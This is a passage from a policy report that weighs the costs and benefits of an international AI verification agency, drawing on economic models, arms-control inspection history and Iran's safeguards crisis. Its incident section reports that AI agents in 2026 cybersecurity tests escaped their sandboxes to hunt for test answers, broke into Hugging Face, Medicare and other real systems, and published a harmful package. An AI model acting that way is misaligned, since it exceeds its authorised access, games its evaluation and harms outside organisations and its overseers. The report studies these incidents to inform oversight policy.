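How long people keep using AI depends on their risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. At the lowest risk aversion Jones considers, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. People then keep using AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about 33%.

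With a risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, and people stop after 4.5 years with a total risk of about 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, the value falls to an eighth, and people stop after 2.4 years, when they are only 27% richer and have accepted a risk of about 2%. At higher values people accept even less risk, because they already live well and more goods would add little to their lives, while extinction would take away everything they have.

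The answer changes if AI also helps people live longer. In a fuller version of the model, Jones finds that people would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved mortality, even with high risk aversion. As a rough calculation, suppose people face a 1% yearly chance of death and discount the future by another 1% a year. Their remaining life is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at full value. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% chance of immediate death would bring the expected value back to 50 years, so they could accept that risk without any gain in consumption.

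This result assumes that the promised medical progress happens and that the people who take the risk are the ones who would benefit. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living, while longer lives today would do little for them. The 10% growth rate and the 1% risk are also just assumptions.

For the agency, the model shows that people with the same forecasts can disagree completely about the cost of a delay. Someone with low risk aversion would lose a great deal if a halt delayed 10% growth. For someone with high risk aversion, a delay cost measured in lost output exaggerates the loss, because it counts each extra dollar at full value however rich people become. (Jones's separate model of how much to spend on making AI safer asks a different question.)

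### The case for waiting

In Jones's model, people know the risk when they choose, whereas in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a society that doesn't yet know how dangerous a technology is but can learn over time. If the technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people learn that the risk is lower than they feared.

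Suppose, as an invented example, that adopting an AI system throughout the economy would bring $100 billion of benefits a year but had a 10% chance of causing $2 trillion of irreversible harm. If a year of testing were certain to reveal the danger, waiting would cost $100 billion in lost benefits and save an expected $200 billion in harm. If the chance of harm were only 2%, waiting would save an expected $40 billion and wouldn't be worthwhile. It also wouldn't be worthwhile at 10% if people could undo the harm for $200 billion, because the expected saving would then be only $20 billion.

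Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that if the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because more is at stake if it goes wrong. Companies would still adopt it too quickly, since other people would bear part of the damage.

This argument supports a delay only if people learn something during it. A testing agency could speed up that learning by running tests and collecting incident reports. A long halt on training might slow it down, because researchers can't study models that nobody has built. The argument also concerns how fast the economy adopts a technology, and a government can restrict the use of AI in hospitals or power stations without stopping developers from training models. It therefore supports staged releases more strongly than a ban on training.

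### Who should answer for the delay

Critics can reasonably attribute the whole delay to the agency if states would never agree to a strict limit without inspections. The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports this view. Harack and colleagues note that states didn't agree to the convention until they had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades. If an AI agency likewise made a halt possible, the lost benefits would be a consequence of creating the agency.

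Defenders of the agency would answer that states might impose cruder limits without it. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could replace some of these bans and let American companies sell more. Nuclear safeguards have similarly eased trade in civilian nuclear technology by reassuring states that buyers won't use it for weapons.

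Verification might also allow development that would otherwise stop. In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 3, people stop using AI after 2.4 years if the yearly risk is 1%. If inspections halved that risk, they would continue for 5.7 years. The agency would then increase the benefits people get from AI rather than delay them.

Both sides make a claim about what states would do without the agency, so the agency's cost should be measured as the cost of delay with it minus the cost of delay without it. Suppose an agreement with inspections would cost $30 billion a year in delayed benefits. If states would otherwise set no limit, the agency is responsible for all $30 billion. If they would set the same limit anyway, it is responsible for none. If they would impose a cruder limit costing $50 billion a year, the agency saves $20 billion. An analyst who gave these possibilities chances of 60%,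 10% and 30% would attribute an expected net cost of $12 billion a year to the agency.

The same counterfactual has to apply to the benefits. If a cruder limit would also have prevented some disasters, only the additional disasters the agency prevents count as benefits of the agency.

The evidence on what states would do is mixed. Export controls show that governments impose blunt limits. But Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers appeared to be backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind each other, which suggests that there might be no limit for verification to replace. The critics' assumption is therefore probably more accurate for a halt on training, which a state would be reluctant to accept while its rival carried on, than for chip exports, which are already restricted.

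## Recorded incidents and what they cost

This report has so far priced only the costs of verification. The most direct evidence about its benefits is harm that has already happened. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI each disclosed that AI agents had got into, or tried to get into, other people's computers without permission. These were misbehaving systems, meaning AI systems that act against instructions or outside their authorised scope, whether or not they do harm.

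### Four cases from 2026

The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face that METR investigated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment to look for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused some training and hired outside investigators. By late July it had found that its agents had breached four other services.

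The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a harmful software package that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day the review began and contacted the victims four days later. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training.

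The Australian case came to light more slowly. An unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. The company says the model saw no personal health records. OpenAI's agents got into at least five federal and state government websites in all, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI apologised, and the government set up a task force and began reviewing its own computer systems.

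AISI had an incident of its own in late July. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI shut down every run within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting real-world harm.

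Neither the three organisations' accounts nor the press reports on the Australian breaches give a monetary figure for outsiders' losses. The published figures cover OpenAI's own investigation.

### Pricing an incident

An incident has up to four main costs: investigation and repair, lost service, harm to people whose data leaked, and a halt to the developer's work.

Investigation is the only cost with real numbers. By early August, OpenAI had spent 3 million GPU hours on it (a GPU hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three infrastructure experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and calls $7 million a safe bet. Two months later, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, according to *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson,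 2026). Information Age adds that the investigation used about 7,000 dedicated chips. That works out at roughly $3 per GPU hour, within the range of $1.33 to $5 implied by the experts' valuations.

At $500,000 a day, 100 days of review would cost $50 million, as much as the cheapest testing agency in the earlier budget would spend in a year. METR's separate investigation was much smaller, using $400,000 of tokens.

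The other three costs have to be estimated from quantities. In a hypothetical example, AI agents being tested break into an online booking service. The service goes down for six hours and loses the records of 200,000 customers.

| Cost | Calculation | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repair | 20 people for 30 days at $1,600 a day, plus $2 million of computing | 3.0 |
| Lost service | 1 million users × 6 hours × $2 an hour, less half because they book later instead | 6.0 |
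| Exposed data | 200,000 people × 2 hours of trouble at $25 an hour, plus $500 of fraud for 1% of them | 11.0 |
| Developer's halted work | 10,000 chips idle for 14 days at $2.50 an hour | 8.4 |
| Total | | 28.4 |

Most of this total depends on how many people used the service and what the agents took. For the actual 2026 cases, the loss from exposed data is probably small. Even if 500 database rows belonged to 500 different people and the exposure cost each of them $500, the loss would be $250,000. For Medicare, it could be close to zero if OpenAI is right that its model saw only statistics, although the government still has to pay for its review.

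Halted work could be the largest cost. OpenAI says its response has brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. The table includes only the cost of idle chips. If a pause also delays the release of a useful model, its users lose money or other benefits. In the previous section's example, a two-week delay cost them $1.9 billion. An analyst should add users' losses only if the pause actually delayed the release.

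### Double counting and share prices

It is easy to count the same loss twice in these sums. Forlini points out that OpenAI may have moved chips from research to the investigation instead of paying for extra ones. In that case the $7 million already accounts for the research those chips would have done, and adding the value of the lost research would count it again. OpenAI's daily spending also covers possible misbehaviour by its agents in tests going back to November 2025. That spending applies to the whole group of incidents, so charging it in full to both Hugging Face and Medicare would count it twice.

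An analyst can also overstate an incident's cost by using market prices or by counting payments between parties as losses. OpenAI reportedly sells computing at a 70% margin, so work that costs it $7 million would cost a customer about $23 million. The other $16 million is profit, not resources used up. Fines and compensation move money from one party to another, so if the analyst has already counted a victim's loss, the developer's payment to that victim is not a second loss.

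Some spending after an incident also provides lasting protection. OpenAI has strengthened its test environments and expanded its monitoring, which it might have had to do anyway. If so, the incident's cost is only the extra expense of doing that work in a hurry.

A fall in a company's share value is a particularly bad measure of the damage to society. Forlini expects OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect the price at which it lists its shares. Such an incident might cut a developer's value by $10 billion because investors expect the developer to lose $6 billion of profit to competitors, pay $3 billion in fines and spend $1 billion on repairs. The competitors would gain most of the $6 billion and the government would receive the $3 billion. Only the $1 billion of repairs would be a loss to society, and the analyst has probably already counted it under repair. The share price can also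 understate the damage, because it excludes harm to outsiders that the company never has to pay for.

### Larger events as stand-ins

With so few priced incidents, analysts have to borrow losses from other computer failures. Three of these are useful for showing scale.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10–20%. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, put insured losses worldwide at $0.4–1.5 billion. Its figure is lower mostly because it counts only insured losses. The outage is a poor match for an AI attack because nobody was trying to break in, no data was stolen and engineers soon knew how to fix it. The update also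 hit millions of machines at once, whereas the agents of 2026 had to break into each organisation separately.

NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in June 2017, spread around the world within hours. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that a White House assessment put the damage at $10 billion. The six companies whose losses he listed lost about $2.3 billion in total, so outsiders can't check most of the official estimate. NotPetya is closer to an AI attack in that it spread without human direction, but its makers designed it to destroy data. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents were looking for answers to test questions, and destroying a server would not have helped them.

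Insurers also model events worse than any on record. In 2023, Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies described a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, with estimates from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity. These estimates measure lost output across the economy, while the CrowdStrike and NotPetya figures mostly measure companies' own losses. The scenario also assumes a successful attack on a target that none of the 2026 agents is known to have reached.

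The choice of stand-in can determine whether the agency is worth its cost. In the first section's hypothetical case, the agency and its rules cost $1.5 billion a year. If the agency could prevent only a $10 billion event that happens once a decade, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year and even a perfect agency wouldn't pay for itself. If it could prevent a $3.5 trillion event with a yearly chance of 1 in 200, the expected loss would be $17.5 billion a year and the break-even risk reduction would be under 9%. But criminals and governments also attack payment systems without the help of misbehaving AI. If misbehaving AI accounted for a tenth of that risk, the break-even figure would be 86%.

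### Would an agency have changed the outcome?

A single inspection of the test environment might not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Continuous monitoring looks more promising. OpenAI already had software that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors after learning what the agents had done.

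An agency would also have had earlier warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A duty to report them might have helped if the agency had read the reports and been able to stop the tests.

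A ceiling on training compute would have done less. The main model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so to block it, states would have had to set the ceiling below what OpenAI had already built. A complete halt starting in early spring would have prevented the attack, because training of the new model began in May or June, but it would also have stopped a great deal of harmless work.

Anthropic's incident is the one an agency could most easily claim it would have prevented. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, both believed that the test machines had no internet access. An inspector could have discovered the mistake within minutes by trying to open a web page from one of them. OpenAI separately reported that a misconfigured environment at Irregular had also given its models internet access, so inspecting Irregular could have protected both developers. Counting chips would not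 have helped, and a compute ceiling would have helped only if it had ruled out three Claude models.

In the Medicare case, the agency's main benefit might have been earlier notice. The government learned of the breach after 84 days, but OpenAI didn't know about it for much of that period. A three-day reporting deadline would therefore have brought the news forward to August, not June. To learn of the breach sooner, the agency would have needed monitoring during the test or the power to search old records. METR and Redwood Research had neither, because OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July (Fortune, 2026), which left out the day of the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

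AISI's incident should worry supporters of an international agency, because AISI is the kind of body they want to create. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. An international agency with a testing mandate would probably want to do the same, so its tests would add some risk. If the agency prevented 20% of expected harm but caused harm equal to 3% of it, it would reduce risk by 17% overall. Outside review of AISI's test design might have caught the problem, since AISI admits that it didn't revisit its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved.

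Checks on containment would have been more useful in these cases than a chip register or a test of the finished model. They are also cheap, since on the earlier budget's assumptions ten specialists with their overhead would cost $3.8–6.8 million a year, the cost of 8 to 14 days of OpenAI's review. An agency could no longer take credit for all of the improvement, because OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools in training or tests, and AISI is adding live monitoring. The agency would add assurance that both organizations keep monitoring and that others do the same.

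### From small incidents to large ones

One problem with using a growing list of incidents to measure how close a catastrophe is is that the list depends on who is looking, so it may grow because of more searching rather than more misbehaviour. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, but Kitson notes that a notification doesn't mean the agents compromised a system. Fortune reports that outside researchers have found further traces, such as nearly 30 edits by agents to a chemistry teacher's wiki. Developers have no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour, according to a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

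Agents took unsanctioned action in about 1 in 12 of AISI's test runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about 1 in 23,500 of its own. These rates cover different behaviour under different rules, and neither applies to ordinary use.

Even a perfect count of small incidents would leave the probability of a very large one almost open. Losses from disasters often follow a power law, in which the yearly number of events costing more than *x* is

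*N*(*x*) = *n* × (*x*₀/*x*)^*α*

Here *n* is the number of events a year that cost more than some small sum *x*₀, and *α* measures how quickly events become rarer as their cost rises. Suppose ten incidents a year cost over $1 million each. An event costing over $1 trillion then happens on average once in 100,000 years if *α* is 1, and once a century if *α* is 0.5.

This change in *α* multiplies the estimate for large incidents by 1,000, whereas doubling the number of small incidents only doubles it. With ten incidents of known cost and a best estimate of 0.75, the standard error of *α* would be about 0.24, which is enough to span the range between those two estimates. Fewer than ten of the 2026 cases have reliable cost figures.

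The formula also assumes that large events are bigger versions of small ones. A catastrophe might need something absent from these cases, such as an agent that wanted to cause damage or control of a power grid. Small incidents can also make a large one less likely if developers fix the weaknesses they expose. However, AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases and depended on people being vigilant, and a more capable agent might have got past them.

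## What past inspection regimes show about risk reduction

Even a reliable estimate of the harm from AI wouldn't show how much of it the agency could prevent. The closest evidence is how often nuclear and chemical inspectors have caught states breaking their commitments, and how other governments responded. Inspectors have been better at catching violations than governments have been at stopping them.

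### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

Baker, who compared the workloads of AI and nuclear inspectors, also reviewed how well verification has worked for treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet (later American-Russian) limits on missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. For each, he found that the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure.

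In about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material (the IAEA's estimate of what one bomb requires, such as 8 kg of plutonium) from a facility under the agency's basic safeguards agreements. The only allegation of serious secret cheating under three missile treaties with extensive inspections came in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile. American officials took about five years to raise the issue, but five years after the accusation Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, mainly by satellites and other national intelligence, was adequate. The sensor network for detecting nuclear explosions picked up all six of North Korea's known tests.

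The weaker systems did much worse. The basic safeguards agreements concentrated on declared facilities, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons by building secret ones that the IAEA failed to notice. Iraq came closest to a bomb. Some of its secret work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and outsiders discovered the programme only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

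Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire them. The basic checks gave early warning in only one of the seven, North Korea, where inspectors found that the government had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Yet none of the seven acquired a weapon while still in the treaty, and North Korea did so only after withdrawing. Wars, air strikes, intelligence agencies and governments' own changes of mind were responsible for much of this, so the outcome is a poor measure of what inspectors achieved.

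### How the rules changed after Iraq

The negotiators of the basic agreements had knowingly left the gap. According to the experts Baker cites, they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought few countries could build a complete nuclear fuel cycle, and considered wide-ranging inspections politically unacceptable.

After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as the power to demand design information earlier and to take environmental samples, which can reveal stray particles of uranium. It also negotiated Additional Protocols, which states can add to their basic agreements. A state with a protocol must report more of its nuclear-related work, including the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can also ask to visit almost any location in the country.

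These powers spread slowly because every state had to ratify its own protocol. The first ones took effect in the late 1990s, and by 2023 over half of the NPT's non-nuclear members had adopted one. The IAEA also needs time to reach conclusions. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements for undeclared nuclear activities.

Changes the IAEA could make by majority vote, such as using new technology during inspections, came years sooner than changes that needed ratification. The founders of an AI agency could therefore save a lot of time by giving it broad powers at the start and letting a majority update the methods. If they can't agree on that, a weak agency may still be a useful beginning. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, and the two superpowers accepted inspections of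 intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

### How much a clean record proves

There is little evidence of how well the strengthened safeguards work, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme with an Additional Protocol in force. The protocol helped in that case by letting inspectors take samples at three suspected sites, where they found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

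Such records prove little. If inspectors catch each violation with probability *d*, they catch all of *n* independent violations with probability *d*ⁿ. A system that catches only 37% of violations would therefore catch three out of three about 5% of the time, and one that catches 61% would catch six out of six, as with the North Korean tests, about as often. Engineers have another reason, based on physics, to be confident in detecting those tests, but they wouldn't have it for a new method of inspecting AI chips.

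Some failures may also have gone undetected. Baker thinks there are probably few secret nuclear arsenals, because states usually want the deterrence and prestige that come from others knowing they have the bomb. Israel and South Africa were slower to announce theirs. This argument is weaker for AI, because a government that used a forbidden model for spying would gain most by keeping it secret.

No one can observe what states would have done without inspections. If safeguards had deterred ten governments from diverting uranium, the record would look the same as if none of them had wanted to. The states that sign a treaty may also be the ones that least want to break it, which would make the inspectors' record look better than if every state had to join.

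### Violations without penalties

Inspectors can report violations, but governments have to decide whether to act on them. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) uses two chemical weapons cases to show how enforcement can fail. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding it in violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into the allegations when Wasil wrote in November 2024.

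Verification had mixed results in Iran, where it led to enforcement for a time. In the 2000s the IAEA confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the Security Council supported sanctions, and the pressure helped to produce the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal and reimposed its own sanctions, which greatly weakened it.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage draws a similar lesson from the later fighting. He observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, "yet bombs are still falling". Agreement on the facts did not settle what to do about them. Brundage supports the idea of an IAEA for AI but cautions against expecting too much from one.

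### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in (Murphy 2026). By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. These dates come from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as the IAEA's latest report.

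That November, the IAEA (2025) said that inspectors had returned to many of the Iranian facilities that the attacks had spared. The next day, Iran cancelled the agreement governing their return, and the war that began in February 2026 stopped field inspections again. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September and have had no access to other facilities.

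Before the June 2025 attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. By 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not locate Iran's 440 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. At 60% enrichment, the 440 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA also doesn't know exactly where an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it holds nuclear material.

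The IAEA says only that it can't rule out diversion of the uranium, and none of this proves that Iran has used it for weapons. Some information is still available from outside. Director General Rafael Grossi said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

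The diplomatic response took much longer than the military one. According to a UK government statement (2026), the IAEA's statute required the Board to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board deferred the report in June and September 2025 and chose not to make it in November. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months after finding it non-compliant. Twenty-three of the 35 members voted in favour, while China, Russia and Niger voted against. The Security Council is unlikely to impose penalties because China and Russia can veto them (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

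Iran blames the attacks for the loss of information. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded details of its nuclear material, as quoted in Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. The attacks did interrupt the inspections, but Iran has also refused to let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Both attacks came after critical IAEA findings. This is worrying for an AI agency because a government that expects inspections to help its enemies justify an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out from the start.

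### What detection is still worth

Supporters of inspection can reply that governments need to know about a violation before they can respond, and that even a slow response may come in time. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to build a weapon after deciding to, at around a year. Brundage thinks the present crisis might have been avoidable if the deal had survived.

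The IAEA sets its inspection intervals by how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, typically one, three or twelve months. Suppose a forbidden AI training run takes three months and inspectors check the site every month. If their checks work, they will find the run after two weeks on average, leaving governments ten or eleven weeks to stop it. A board that took 15 months to refer the case would be far too late. An AI agency would therefore need its members to agree on responses in advance, such as an automatic halt to chip deliveries. Brundage warns that some dangerous changes to AI systems might take only hours or minutes, and advance agreement would hardly help with those.

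Inspections also reassure states that keep the rules, whether or not inspectors catch any violations. If a government can see that its rivals are meeting basic safety standards, it has less reason to cut corners to stay ahead. Wasil adds that, to be useful, an AI agreement only has to last long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced systems safely.

The formula for risk reduction in the first section left these effects out. A fuller version is

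*r* = *m* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d* × *a*]

Here *m*, *d* and *a* are the first section's fractions for the monitored share of harm, timely detection and action. The fraction of monitored harm that never arises because developers expect checks or feel less pressure to race is *s*. With the earlier values of 90%, 60% and 50% for *m*, *d* and *a*, an *s* of 20% raises the risk reduction from 27% to 40%.

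If the chance of action then falls to 10%, the total drops to 22%, nearly all of it from *s*. Even 22% may be too high, because a developer has little to fear from inspectors whose reports everyone ignores. Reassurance might last longer than deterrence under weak enforcement.

### Who inspects, and who accuses

The Uppsala study by Andersson Sundén and colleagues covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, 95% of the mechanisms had the parties inspect each other. Under one such treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years to watch what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

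Having states inspect each other gets unwieldy when a treaty has many members. Treaties among several states used inspectors from an international institution for 47.4% of their mechanisms, compared with 4.9% for two-state treaties. Such inspectors spare each state from checking all the others, and a government finds it harder to dismiss their findings as an enemy's propaganda. An AI agreement between only the United States and China could therefore work without a large agency, but one with thirty members probably couldn't.

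Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. They can run the same cameras, seals and sensors across many countries for decades, whereas two rival states may prefer their own satellites. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with this surveillance come from two-state treaties. The Uppsala researchers think an AI treaty with many members should also include such a clause, because governments themselves will probably do some of the monitoring of power use and chip movements.

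These figures describe what treaties provided for, and they don't show whether institutional inspectors or remote monitoring caught more violations. The study came out of a two-day research event.

The most serious weakness identified in the Uppsala study is that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. These are short-notice visits that one state requests because it suspects another, and the OPCW can launch one within 12 hours. The study gives no figures for how often states hold back, but their incentives make the claim plausible. The accuser risks a quarrel with both countries, and damage to its credibility if inspectors find nothing. If they find something, the patron can still protect the violator, as Russia did for Syria.

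For AI, the problem would be worse, since the countries with the most important data centres are great powers. The Uppsala researchers propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would make it easier to start an inspection, but the suspected state would still have to admit the inspectors, and other states would still have to act on the result. Members would also have to accept some false alarms, including at their own companies.

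### What carries over to AI

Nuclear safeguards depend on what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, which Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains as the ability to track the location and condition of nuclear material. Uranium can be in only one place at a time, so if Iran let inspectors back in and they found the whole missing stock, they could conclude that it hadn't gone into a weapon. Finding an AI model where its developer left it proves much less, since an hour without monitoring might be enough for someone to copy it.

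Uses of AI are also harder to tell apart than uses of nuclear technology. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent of environmental sampling, since a dangerous training run doesn't leave telltale particles nearby. Even in Iran, inspectors could measure enrichment far more easily than they could learn whether leaders had decided to build a bomb, a question on which the United States and Israel seemed to disagree. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem. He expects inspectors to manage the ten largest data centres but to have much more trouble with the top hundred or thousand. They might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature to speed up its research.

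Old inspection methods are also less useful for AI because it changes so quickly. The chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. At that rate, the roughly seven years between the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme and the first Additional Protocols would cover three to fourteen rounds of AI development.

The concentrated chip supply chain should make AI easier to monitor than nuclear technology in one respect. Brundage contrasts the nine nuclear powers with a single TSMC and a single ASML. The analogy between nuclear and AI verification has to be judged method by method, as *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) does for 24 IAEA techniques.

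### More actors for the same budget

An agency that works well at first may become less effective even if its rules and funding stay the same. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, explains why with an economic framework. Once one developer has demonstrated a dangerous capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce. As the cost falls, more groups find the capability worth the cost, and the authorities have more of them to watch or restrain.

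Suppose ten groups can profitably reproduce a capability today, and the number doubles every year as costs fall. If adequate monitoring costs $5 million per group each year, an agency with an annual budget of $300 million can monitor 60 groups. That is enough to cover the 40 groups that exist after two years, but not the 80 that exist after three.

In the example, export controls that doubled the cost of the capability would delay this by about a year. That fits Sytsma's conclusion that such controls delay the technology's spread but don't contain it permanently. He recommends enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly with the number of groups. If the agency spent $100 million on a shared monitoring system and $1 million on each group, it could cover 200 groups, which would be enough until year four.

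Sytsma would use the extra time to build defences against the later stages of misuse. Someone who uses a model to help design a biological weapon, for instance, still needs materials and equipment to produce it, and governments may be able to control these after the model has spread. An agency that watches only large data centres would miss these later stages. It could do more about the most advanced models, which only a few developers can afford to train at any one time.

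### A range for each mandate

The ranges below are judgements, because there are no records of AI inspections to calculate them from. They are based on the assumption that the United States and China both join, so that monitored developers account for 90% of expected harm. They include only the risk reduction that the agency adds to existing company and government checks.

| Mandate | Harm that never arises (*s*) | Chance of detecting the rest in time (*d*) | Chance of action (*a*) | Risk reduction (*r*) |
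|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1–5% | 10–30% | 40–70% | 4–22% |
| Inspection | 2–10% | 15–40% | 40–70% | 7–32% |
| Limits | 5–35% | 15–50% | 20–60% | 7–49% |

The low detection rates are close to the one-in-seven record of basic nuclear safeguards. The high rates are well below the 90% or more that inspectors aim for with declared nuclear material, because an AI agency has to recognise dangerous behaviour as well as detect missing equipment. Testers can find a weakness that the developer overlooked, but they may miss what happens between tests. Inspections add some protection against unreported models and hidden computing.

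Findings are more likely to lead to action under the testing and inspection mandates than the Iran case might suggest. Developers usually want to fix accidental faults, as the responses to the 2026 incidents showed, and governments can give orders to their own companies. Under a limits mandate, the violator could be a government with a veto in the Security Council, so the estimated range for the likelihood of action starts lower.

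The limits mandate has the widest range of estimated risk reduction because a ceiling or halt might prevent the most dangerous models from being built at all, or might push their development into secret sites. In its high case, about two-thirds of the risk reduction comes from harm that never arises, which can't be measured from arms control history. Anyone who uses the high-case figure also has to count the full cost of the delay the ceiling would cause.

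If neither the United States nor China joined and members' developers accounted for only 20% of expected harm, the ranges would fall to about 1–5% for testing, 2–7% for inspection and 2–11% for limits. Even if both countries joined, the ranges would gradually fall as advanced AI became cheaper to reproduce. If groups outside the agency's reach came to account for 40% of the harm instead of 10%, every figure in the table's last column would fall by a third.

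## Economic models of the value of avoiding catastrophe

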